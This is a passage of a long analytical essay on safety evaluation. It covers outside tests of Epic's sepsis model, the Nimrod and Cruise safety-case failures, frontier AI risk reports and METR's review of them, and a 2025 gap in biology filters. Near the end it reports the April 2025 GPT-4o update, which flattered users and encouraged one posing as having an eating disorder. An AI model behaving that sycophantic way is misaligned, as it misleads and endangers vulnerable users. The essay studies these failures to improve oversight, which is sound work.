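Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that the two sides had used different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins, and he didn't accuse Epic of miscalculating.

Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, and the model's score rises at 10:15 because of the order. Depending on how the test treats the timing, it can count that score as a successful prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team excluded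 scores that came after a doctor had acted. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model couldn't separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

A hospital could have found this problem with a simple threat model, by tracing the path from the patient to the alert and asking what information the model has that the doctor doesn't. If the model's inputs include the doctor's own orders, the alert may come too late to help. The model was proprietary, so the hospital would have needed Epic's help to get a full list of inputs, but it could have asked for one without doing any statistical analysis.

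The model's accuracy also depends on the hospital, so the definition of sepsis doesn't explain the whole difference. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy in that study ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis.

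Patel and colleagues combined outside tests of several Epic models and compared them with the company's own figures:

| Epic model | Epic's figure | Outside tests combined |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration model held up almost exactly, so a developer's own tests can be a good guide. But a buyer couldn't have known in advance which figures would hold up. Some of the differences come from testing a model on an unusual group. The end-of-life model reached 0.82 in a large study of people aged 65 or older, but only 0.71 and 0.73 in two studies of cancer patients.

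### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, designed to address the earlier criticisms. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past records. Epic reported an accuracy between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. All four had adjusted the model to their own patients first. The researchers compared them at whatever score would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

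| Health system | Accuracy | Score needed | Correct alerts | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version outperformed version 1 at every site, and this time Epic's own figures were close to the outside results or slightly below them. On the same patients, version 1 had an accuracy between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the health system. The top of that range is slightly above what Epic originally reported, so version 1 could reach the reported figure in at least one health system.

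Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. Of every 100 sepsis cases at Michigan, about 30 had no reliable score beforehand. An alert that catches 60% of the other 70 finds 42 of the original 100. The accuracy figure of 0.82 is correct, but a doctor could easily assume that it covers every patient who arrives.

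The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a single recommended threshold on a model card would produce very different results in the two places. Police face recognition had the same problem, because the right setting depended on the length of the watchlist.

False alarms also remain common. To catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

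*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that version 2 of the model had an accuracy of 0.86 when judged once per hospital stay, but 0.62 when judged on each separate prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Both figures are correct, but the first is useful for deciding which patients to watch during their stay, while the second is closer to what a nurse experiences when the alerts arrive.

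The 2026 tests have weaknesses too. Wong, Currey and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated don't count as missed cases. The alerts may also have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They also didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

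### An empty field and a figure from elsewhere

Epic's figure of "0.76 to 0.83" is more dangerous than default text in a risk section, because a hospital that reads the figure may think it has its answer and see no reason to investigate. A buyer who finds the default text at least knows that the information is missing. Hospitals that relied on Epic's figure accepted an answer on trust.

The two problems also need different solutions. Hugging Face could refuse to publish a popular model until its developer replaces the default text, and cheap software could check for gaps. Developers would probably write some filler, but also some useful warnings. This check would not have helped with the sepsis model, because Epic had filled in the field. A hospital has to test the model on its own patients, much as Amsterdam tested its own system in a live trial.

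American disclosure rules deal mainly with the first problem. Under a 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services, makers of certified health record software must tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including how developers tested them, though even a complete disclosure would only describe how a model performed elsewhere. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements as part of wider cuts to its health software rules. A hospital buying a model in late 2026 should check whether it still has a right to this information and, if not, ask for it in the contract.

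A hospital can test the model locally without putting patients at risk by running it silently for a few months, comparing its scores with later diagnoses, and counting the alerts staff would have received. This is harder for a small hospital, which may have few sepsis cases and no statistician. Several hospitals could share the work, but they would still need to look at each site's results separately.

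Many hospitals have also been slow to act on published evidence. Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have tested it and found that it works well for their patients. For the rest, better documentation would make little difference, since the evidence against the model has been public since 2021 and its replacement has been available since 2022.

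## Safety cases for the Nimrod aircraft and the Cruise robotaxi

Epic's accuracy figures came from other hospitals, so a buyer couldn't be sure they would hold for its own patients. A safety case should leave less uncertainty, because its writers must name the system and setting it covers.

Two accidents bear on whether being this specific is enough. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in mid-air about a year after its safety case was completed. In 2023 a driverless taxi from the American company Cruise dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, months after the company reported that its cars crashed less often than human drivers.

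### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases grew out of disasters such as the 1957 Windscale reactor fire and the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025). Their logic comes from Stephen Toulmin, who described in the 1950s how people defend a conclusion they can't prove. They state a claim, offer evidence, explain why the evidence supports the claim, and admit the circumstances in which the claim might be false.

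Engineers split the main claim into smaller ones until they can attach evidence to each. In Hawkins's example, the main claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Other documents define the pump, routine use and "adequately safe". The argument has a branch for each danger in the engineers' hazard log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. If the pump could also give a patient an electric shock and nobody had logged it, all three branches could be sound and the main claim would still be false.

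A fragment for a driverless car that must stop after a collision might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | After a collision that may have involved a person, the car stops and stays still until a remote operator confirms that nobody is under or beside it |
| Setting | City streets with a limit of 25 mph, day and night, with nobody in the car |
| Argument | The car detects every such collision and locks its brakes, only the operator can release them, and the operator can see all around the car |
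| Evidence | Track tests with dummies, records of past collisions, and trials of what operators can see |
| Known objection | In every track test the dummy stood upright in front of the car, so nobody knows whether an operator would see a person lying underneath |

Hawkins distinguishes objections that rebut a claim from those that undercut it. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log from a car that hit a cyclist and then drove on. An undercutting objection shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, without showing that the claim is false. The objection in the table undercuts the argument, because tests with a standing dummy reveal little about a person under the car. The engineers could answer it by running new tests or adding a camera, but if they can't answer it, they shouldn't make the claim.

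### The Nimrod on paper and the Nimrod in the air

Nimrod XV230 was flying a mission over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 when a fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

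The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of the aircraft's safety case. A Ministry of Defence team completed it, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE nevertheless gave the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "tolerable".

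So the safety case did include the fire hazard. BAE found it and didn't resolve it, and the ministry then rated it too low. Some of the reasons are in the safety case manual of Britain's Military Aviation Authority, *MASSC Issue 3*, which compares the document with the aircraft:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
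| Crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
| Insulation covered the hot ducts | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

If the leak estimate is read as a rate for a whole aircraft, a fleet would have to fly 30 million hours a year to have 30 leaks, which would take more than 3,400 aircraft in the air all year round. A mechanic could have quickly corrected the estimate. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base had no part in the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed.

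The safety case also left out the most likely source of the fuel. During refuelling, a valve could release fuel, which could then run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in near the duct. The RAF had seen this happen on earlier flights.

The Nimrod safety case counts as specific under the name-swapping check from the first section, because no other aircraft had these ducts and valves. But it wrongly described the RAF's Nimrods as having fire protection and complete insulation. Writers have to inspect a system to describe its specifics accurately.

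Haddon-Cave called the work "a lamentable job from start to finish" and traced it to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which led people to see the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. That claim is counterfactual but convincing, because H73 was already on the list and anyone could have checked the facts about it on the aircraft.

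### What Cruise claimed about its cars

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco by 2023, some with no human driver. Its 2022 safety report covered its safety management system and an outside review board. *How safe are Cruise robotaxis?* (Wessling, 2022) reports that the cars had driven 500,000 driverless miles without a major incident. After a million driverless miles, Cruise reported that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers, 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury, and 92% fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor. GM's stated goal was for its self-driving cars to operate "free of unreasonable safety risks".

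These figures are evidence for the broad claim that Cruise's cars crash less often than human drivers do. They are very weak evidence about what a car does after it hits somebody, and Cruise never published a detailed argument about that.

Even the broad claim was doubtful. In August 2023 the City and County of San Francisco (2023) objected that Cruise had driven too few driverless miles for a statistically significant comparison with human crash rates. The city also argued that crash rates missed much of the problem, such as cars that stopped in front of emergency vehicles. A simple calculation supports the statistical objection. If a kind of accident has not happened in a million miles, we can be 95% confident only that it happens less than about three times per million miles. Even bad drivers would trap somebody under a car far less often than that.

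### The crash of 2 October 2023

After the crash, Cruise commissioned a legal report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, used both to reconstruct the events. This timeline comes from Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, and counts from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman:

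| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman steps into the crosswalk against the signal. The robotaxi speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph as she crosses its lane |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane. Braking at this moment would have avoided the collision |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies this as a side impact |
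| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops, with the woman underneath |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, and drags her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software responds to a slipping wheel by slowing the car |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, with a tyre on her legs |

The woman survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after a side impact. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent blamed three errors for the car moving after it hit the woman. The software had lost track of her, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had the wrong position for the car. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop. The front bumper had hit her first, but she was so close that the car's body largely hid her from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise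 them.

Exponent found no failed hardware or software. The Nimrod may not have had a broken part either, because the valve and the duct worked as the designers intended. In each case the danger came from the way working parts combined, and tests of the separate parts would be unlikely to reveal it.

Cruise had some reason to program its cars to pull over. The company had faced intense criticism for robotaxis that blocked streets, and after a minor collision such as a scraped door, a car should get out of the way. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that this pressure may explain the decision, though Exponent's public report doesn't confirm it. Koopman argues that the car should still have waited for a remote operator. The remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving, so the wait would have been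 short.

The claim in the table for the imaginary car applies to any collision that may have involved a person. Cruise's rule was weaker because it let the car move if the software reported a side impact. An engineer could have undercut an argument for that rule by pointing out that sensor coverage is worst right beside the car, where the software has to determine what happened. This objection is easier to think of after the crash, but an engineer could have raised it using only a drawing of the sensors' blind spots, without imagining the Nissan.

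### Whether Cruise had foreseen the danger

In discussions after the crash, Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman disagrees, because a car can easily throw a pedestrian into the next lane. A safety team only needs to ask what the car will do if a person is underneath it and the software hasn't detected this, without predicting the exact sequence of events.

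The public record doesn't show whether anyone at Cruise asked that question before October 2023, tested the answer, or judged the danger too unlikely to matter. Safety engineering was outside the scope of both commissioned reports, and Stanford CIS (2024) describes Exponent's analysis as heavily redacted. The pull-over rule shows that somebody had considered the general subject of movement after a collision. After the crash, the chief executive called it an "extremely rare event", which is consistent with Cruise having rated the danger as unlikely but doesn't show that it had done so beforehand. Putting Cruise's failure under any one of the five kinds of miss would therefore be a guess.

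### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, defines a safety case in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) as an argument for why a system is safe. Her best-known criticism, as Hawkins summarises it, is that making such an argument invites confirmation bias. People who start from the conclusion that a system is safe look for evidence that supports it and tend to ignore the rest. She also objects that companies often write safety cases when the design is finished, which adds to the pressure to find the system safe and leaves little chance to change the design.

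For example, a team that wants to show that its car stops safely after a collision might run a thousand tests with a standing dummy. Each success makes the argument look stronger, but none of the tests shows what happens when a person is under the car. If the team had instead been asked to find a way the car could injure somebody after a crash, they would probably have tested with a dummy under the car early on. A threat model has this advantage over a safety case even when the same engineers write both.

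Haddon-Cave found the same weakness in military safety cases generally and called them "self-fulfilling prophesies". He recommended renaming them "risk cases", and he wanted the armed forces to write them themselves, keep them short, and give crews and mechanics a major role. He still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. But *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias.

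### Objections, reviewers and updates

Defenders of safety cases answer that writers can build doubt into the process. In Hawkins's method, writers stop after each step of the argument, look for reasons it might be wrong, and deal with them before continuing. Some engineers also write a second case for the opposite conclusion. This seems the best reply to Leveson because it gives somebody the job of finding the failure. It works less well if the writers choose their own objections, because they can pick the ones they know how to answer.

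Independent review helps only if the reviewer reads the safety argument and compares it with the aircraft. QinetiQ, the Nimrod's independent reviewer, approved BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. The Military Aviation Authority now looks for evidence of independent review by people free from undue commercial, peer or rank pressure, though it leaves the choice of reviewer to those responsible for the safety case. Cruise also had an outside board, but the public record doesn't show whether the board considered the pull-over rule.

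The remaining reply is that a safety case should change as engineers learn from incidents. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". But the full safety case could be read at only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, so few people could have compared the rupture with what BAE had written about the duct.

Cruise also had a warning in August 2023, when one of its cars hit a fire engine and California's Department of Motor Vehicles limited the size of its fleet. After the October crash, Cruise kept its cars on the road. Its contractors at the scene found signs that the car had dragged the woman, but the company at first recorded the crash as minor. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the time the company met officials the next day, but Cruise didn't draw the officials' attention to it and left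 it out of its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, by the department's account, Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. In January 2025, NHTSA closed its investigation into the cars' caution around pedestrians (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Cruise could have made an honest update within hours, because it had the video. It failed to do so because managers were concentrating on the news coverage, a problem that no safety case format would have fixed.

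### Robotaxi safety cases by 2026

Robotaxi companies now write more about their safety cases than Cruise did. GM's *Building the case for AV safety* (March 2026) describes developing safety cases throughout the life of the company's technology, from data collection and supervised tests to the final product. If GM does what it describes, this answers Leveson's complaint about arguments that come too late. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* covers a safety case, a review board and a risk register.

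Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, published its approach to safety cases seven months before the Cruise crash. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out criteria for judging the car's behaviour, including how severe a conflict on the road could be and what role the car plays in it. The role matters because a car may have to respond to a crash it didn't start, as Cruise's did.

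The statistical evidence has also improved. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than an average human driver would have had over the same distance, or 47 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 50. If the comparison is fair, that difference is far too large to be luck. Waymo therefore has much better evidence for its average safety than Cruise had. But a good average doesn't rule out a dangerous response to a rare event, so a passenger or regulator also needs the detailed argument. Descriptions of review boards and risk registers don't show which objections anyone raised or how the engineers answered them.

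### Whether safety cases work

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for their value "poor", although all three study safety cases professionally. The main earlier review of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own work. The practitioners were often positive, but people who have spent months on a document may overrate it. Reports of successful projects that used safety cases are little more than detailed anecdotes.

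An experiment would be very hard to run, because companies rarely publish their safety cases and no manager would pay to certify the same aircraft twice by different methods. Even comparing two companies fairly would be difficult, because their systems and working conditions differ.

Habli and colleagues therefore want to compare safety cases with the alternatives rather than with nothing. One alternative, closer to a template, is a detailed industry standard that specifies what engineers must build and test. A rule requiring fire suppression in every area with both fuel and hot pipes would have exposed the missing system on the Nimrod, if somebody had checked the aircraft. A rule for robotaxis would have been harder to write in 2023, because the industry had little experience of what goes wrong after a collision.

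They also want researchers to find out how safety cases have an effect, if they do. Writing one may make engineers understand their system better. If so, a company that hires consultants or uses software to produce the document may not get this benefit. The Nimrod fits this explanation, because the people who flew and repaired the aircraft learned nothing from its safety case, which most of them had never heard of. Researchers could test the idea fairly cheaply by asking engineers to predict how their system will fail, before and after they write the argument, and comparing the predictions with later incidents.

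## Safety arguments for the most capable AI models

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models worry about disasters that haven't happened, such as an amateur making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Unlike Cruise, which could count its crashes, they have no accident record to check their safety arguments against.

Developers of the most capable AI models base their safety arguments on tests. A developer identifies a path to severe harm and chooses tests that stand in for steps on that path. It sets a level of ability (a "capability threshold") at which it will add safeguards, then judges whether the model has reached that level.

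Developers publish many of the results in system cards when they release a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now also publishes periodic risk reports that cover its safeguards and the models it uses only internally. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and rated four dangers: sabotage by an AI model, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons.

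### A novice's path to a biological weapon

The path to an attack with known weapons starts with a person or small group that wants to kill many people but lacks the expertise. They would have to plan the project, get materials, do months of laboratory work and carry out the attack. Anthropic assumes that a novice would need a model's help dozens of times over weeks or months, so it worries most about safeguard failures that would allow sustained help. It says it can't be confident about this, because one long planning session might also be enough.

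Nobody can safely test the whole path, so Anthropic tests parts of it:

| Test | Stands in for | Result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day planning trial | Planning the project | People with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and people with only the internet 25%, a ratio of 2.53 | A ratio of 2.8 |
| Long conversations with biosecurity experts | Guidance along the way | Claude Opus 4 substantially raised the risk in places, but made critical errors | Experts' judgment |
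| Long virology tasks done by the model | Designing laboratory work | Best Claude scores of 0.89 and 0.91 | 0.8 |
| Virology questions with images | Specialist knowledge | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, and human experts 22% | None |

The planning result was below the threshold, but not safely below it. Anthropic gives the 63% score a margin of 13 points either way, and 76% would have meant a ratio of about 3. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Opus 4 anyway, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It has since applied them to every model of similar or greater ability, and it reserves the expensive planning trial for weaker models.

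This seems a sensible way to use an uncertain threshold, but it changes the argument from "the model can't help" to "the safeguards stop it from helping". When Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", it relied mainly on filters that scan conversations and block dangerous answers.

Many developers' biology tests also resemble laboratory work less than a planning trial does. Epoch AI, a research group, found that automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biology risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such questions are easy to repeat and compare, but they don't test whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work.

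### 153 novices in a laboratory

One assumption on this path is that a model which helps people write better plans also helps them do better laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models without safety filters as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

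The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. The available models included Claude Opus 4, which had greatly raised scores in Anthropic's planning trial. The two trials set different tasks, but their contrasting results are a good reason not to treat a better plan as proof of better laboratory work.

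The secondary results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

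The researchers then pooled the data and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. If AI made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed. But the estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3, so the gains may not multiply in practice.

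The trial's main weakness is that only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. I therefore read it as decent evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one.

In the trial, the models often made mistakes when a task required precise technical choices, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it helped, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

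These results don't show how much a model from late 2026 would help the same people. Later models may make fewer mistakes, users are getting more practice, and some AI tools now specialise in biology. A real attempt would probably be harder than the study, because it would also require obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. A developer who cited it as evidence that a current model is safe would make the same mistake as a hospital that relied on Epic's accuracy figure from elsewhere.

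### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic also claimed in its February report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was "very low", because the model was far from able to do that work by itself. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reviewed this part of the report.

Anthropic had four main kinds of evidence: a software benchmark, two sets of internal research tasks, a staff survey, and charts of how fast its models were improving. The research tasks were no longer much use. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the top on most of one set. On the other it scored 0.613, and only a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic kept its verdict and relied mostly on the survey, which asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within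 three months, given better tools. According to the report, none thought it could.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen it, so even a unanimous result couldn't establish that the risk was very low.
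- Five people had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers were reassuring.
- The survey told staff that it would help to rule the higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Even if people still chose the direction of research, a model that did all the rest could speed up AI progress enormously. The report dealt only with full automation.

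METR (2026) also reports that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no, although that person never directly answered the question. The correct result was 15 people who thought it unlikely and one unknown.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. A safety argument can therefore reach the right conclusion on inadequate evidence, so the absence of a disaster does not show that the evidence was adequate.

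Anthropic responded only in part, telling METR that the fifth person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to add that the survey assumed only "modest" improvements to the model's tools, so METR dropped those two objections from an updated review. It kept its objections to the survey's design and to the wider argument.

The review had limits too. METR started it in March and published it in May, when Opus 4.6 had already been in use for months, so the review could not have affected the release. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, but didn't use it. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto conspicuous. METR wants future agreements to limit this right to the removal of sensitive information.

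### The contractors missing from the February report

METR didn't review the sections on biological weapons, and one of them had a serious gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, the biology filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even a low-skilled attacker.

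Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197, most of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. But it changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks other gaps are more likely to exist.

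Anthropic says its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report did list customers who could use Claude without the filters, including a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions and users of a government version. Anthropic had therefore considered who was allowed to bypass the filters, but its list was incomplete.

NHS England made a similar mistake when it drew Copilot's data flow but didn't trace who had written the emails. Anthropic's analysis of what a novice would need was detailed, but it didn't help with a route to the model that was missing from the list. A fairly generic question might have helped: "List every way that anyone can reach this model, and say when you last tested the filters on each." Someone with no knowledge of biology could write that question, though answering it requires knowledge of the company's systems.

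Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. The gap is public because the company found and reported it, so comparing developers by their disclosed failures would penalize the more open ones.

### How much developers publish

Outsiders can check whether a test matches a step in a path to harm only if the developer publishes the steps. Most developers don't publish them in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or paths to harm. xAI's five-step account of AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons was the most detailed.

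None of the 12 companies gave the probability or severity of the scenarios they modelled, and none had a clear process for discovering new kinds of risk. Many thresholds were vague. If a threshold is "meaningful uplift", for example, the developer has to decide afterwards what was meaningful. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%.

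SaferAI graded companies only on their frameworks, so a company could do good threat modeling in private, or publish it elsewhere, and still score badly. For example, Anthropic's February report contains far more about paths to harm than the policy SaferAI graded. SaferAI also scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. xAI got one of the two highest scores for modeling risks and the lowest, 5%, for its plans to reduce them. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

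Even a precise capability threshold doesn't measure how likely a disaster is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would try, their chance of success at each step, and the damage. These estimates could show which step matters most and needs a better test. American aviation rules, for comparison, allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. But aviation has decades of data, while Murray and colleagues have to rely on experts' guesses, and they have tried their method mainly on cyberattacks. Such guesses can be wrong. For example, the experts consulted before Hong and colleagues' trial expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI, almost twice the real figure.

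The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus on what qualifies.

### Whether the tests would catch a sudden jump

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests for such thresholds would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

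Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, a much better model gets almost the same score. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest tests of research ability no longer show improvement. Trials with people could still show a difference, but they are slow. The trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in the laboratory, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before it ended.

The threshold has also changed, from AI that could "significantly help" people make new weapons to, by August, AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said then that its models might give significant help to the relevant attackers but did not meet the new definition. The new wording may describe the danger better, since plenty of ordinary software helps an expert. But it also means that a model that might have met the old definition is now below the threshold, even though the model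 is the same.

In February, Anthropic estimated, with low confidence, that its models had been improving at a fairly steady exponential rate for about a year. If that continues, each model should be only somewhat better than the one before, and the tests have a reasonable chance of keeping up.

A developer can also rely less on noticing the jump by adding safeguards before a model clearly needs them, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. These safeguards also hinder legitimate biologists, which is why the life sciences company needed its exemptions.

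## Red-team testing and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI developers set release thresholds mainly with catastrophes in mind. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update with a much more ordinary fault, which made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. It had done well on most of OpenAI's tests, although some experienced testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI then published two accounts of what went wrong, so outsiders can compare the checks with the failure in some detail.

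### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, which the model gave.

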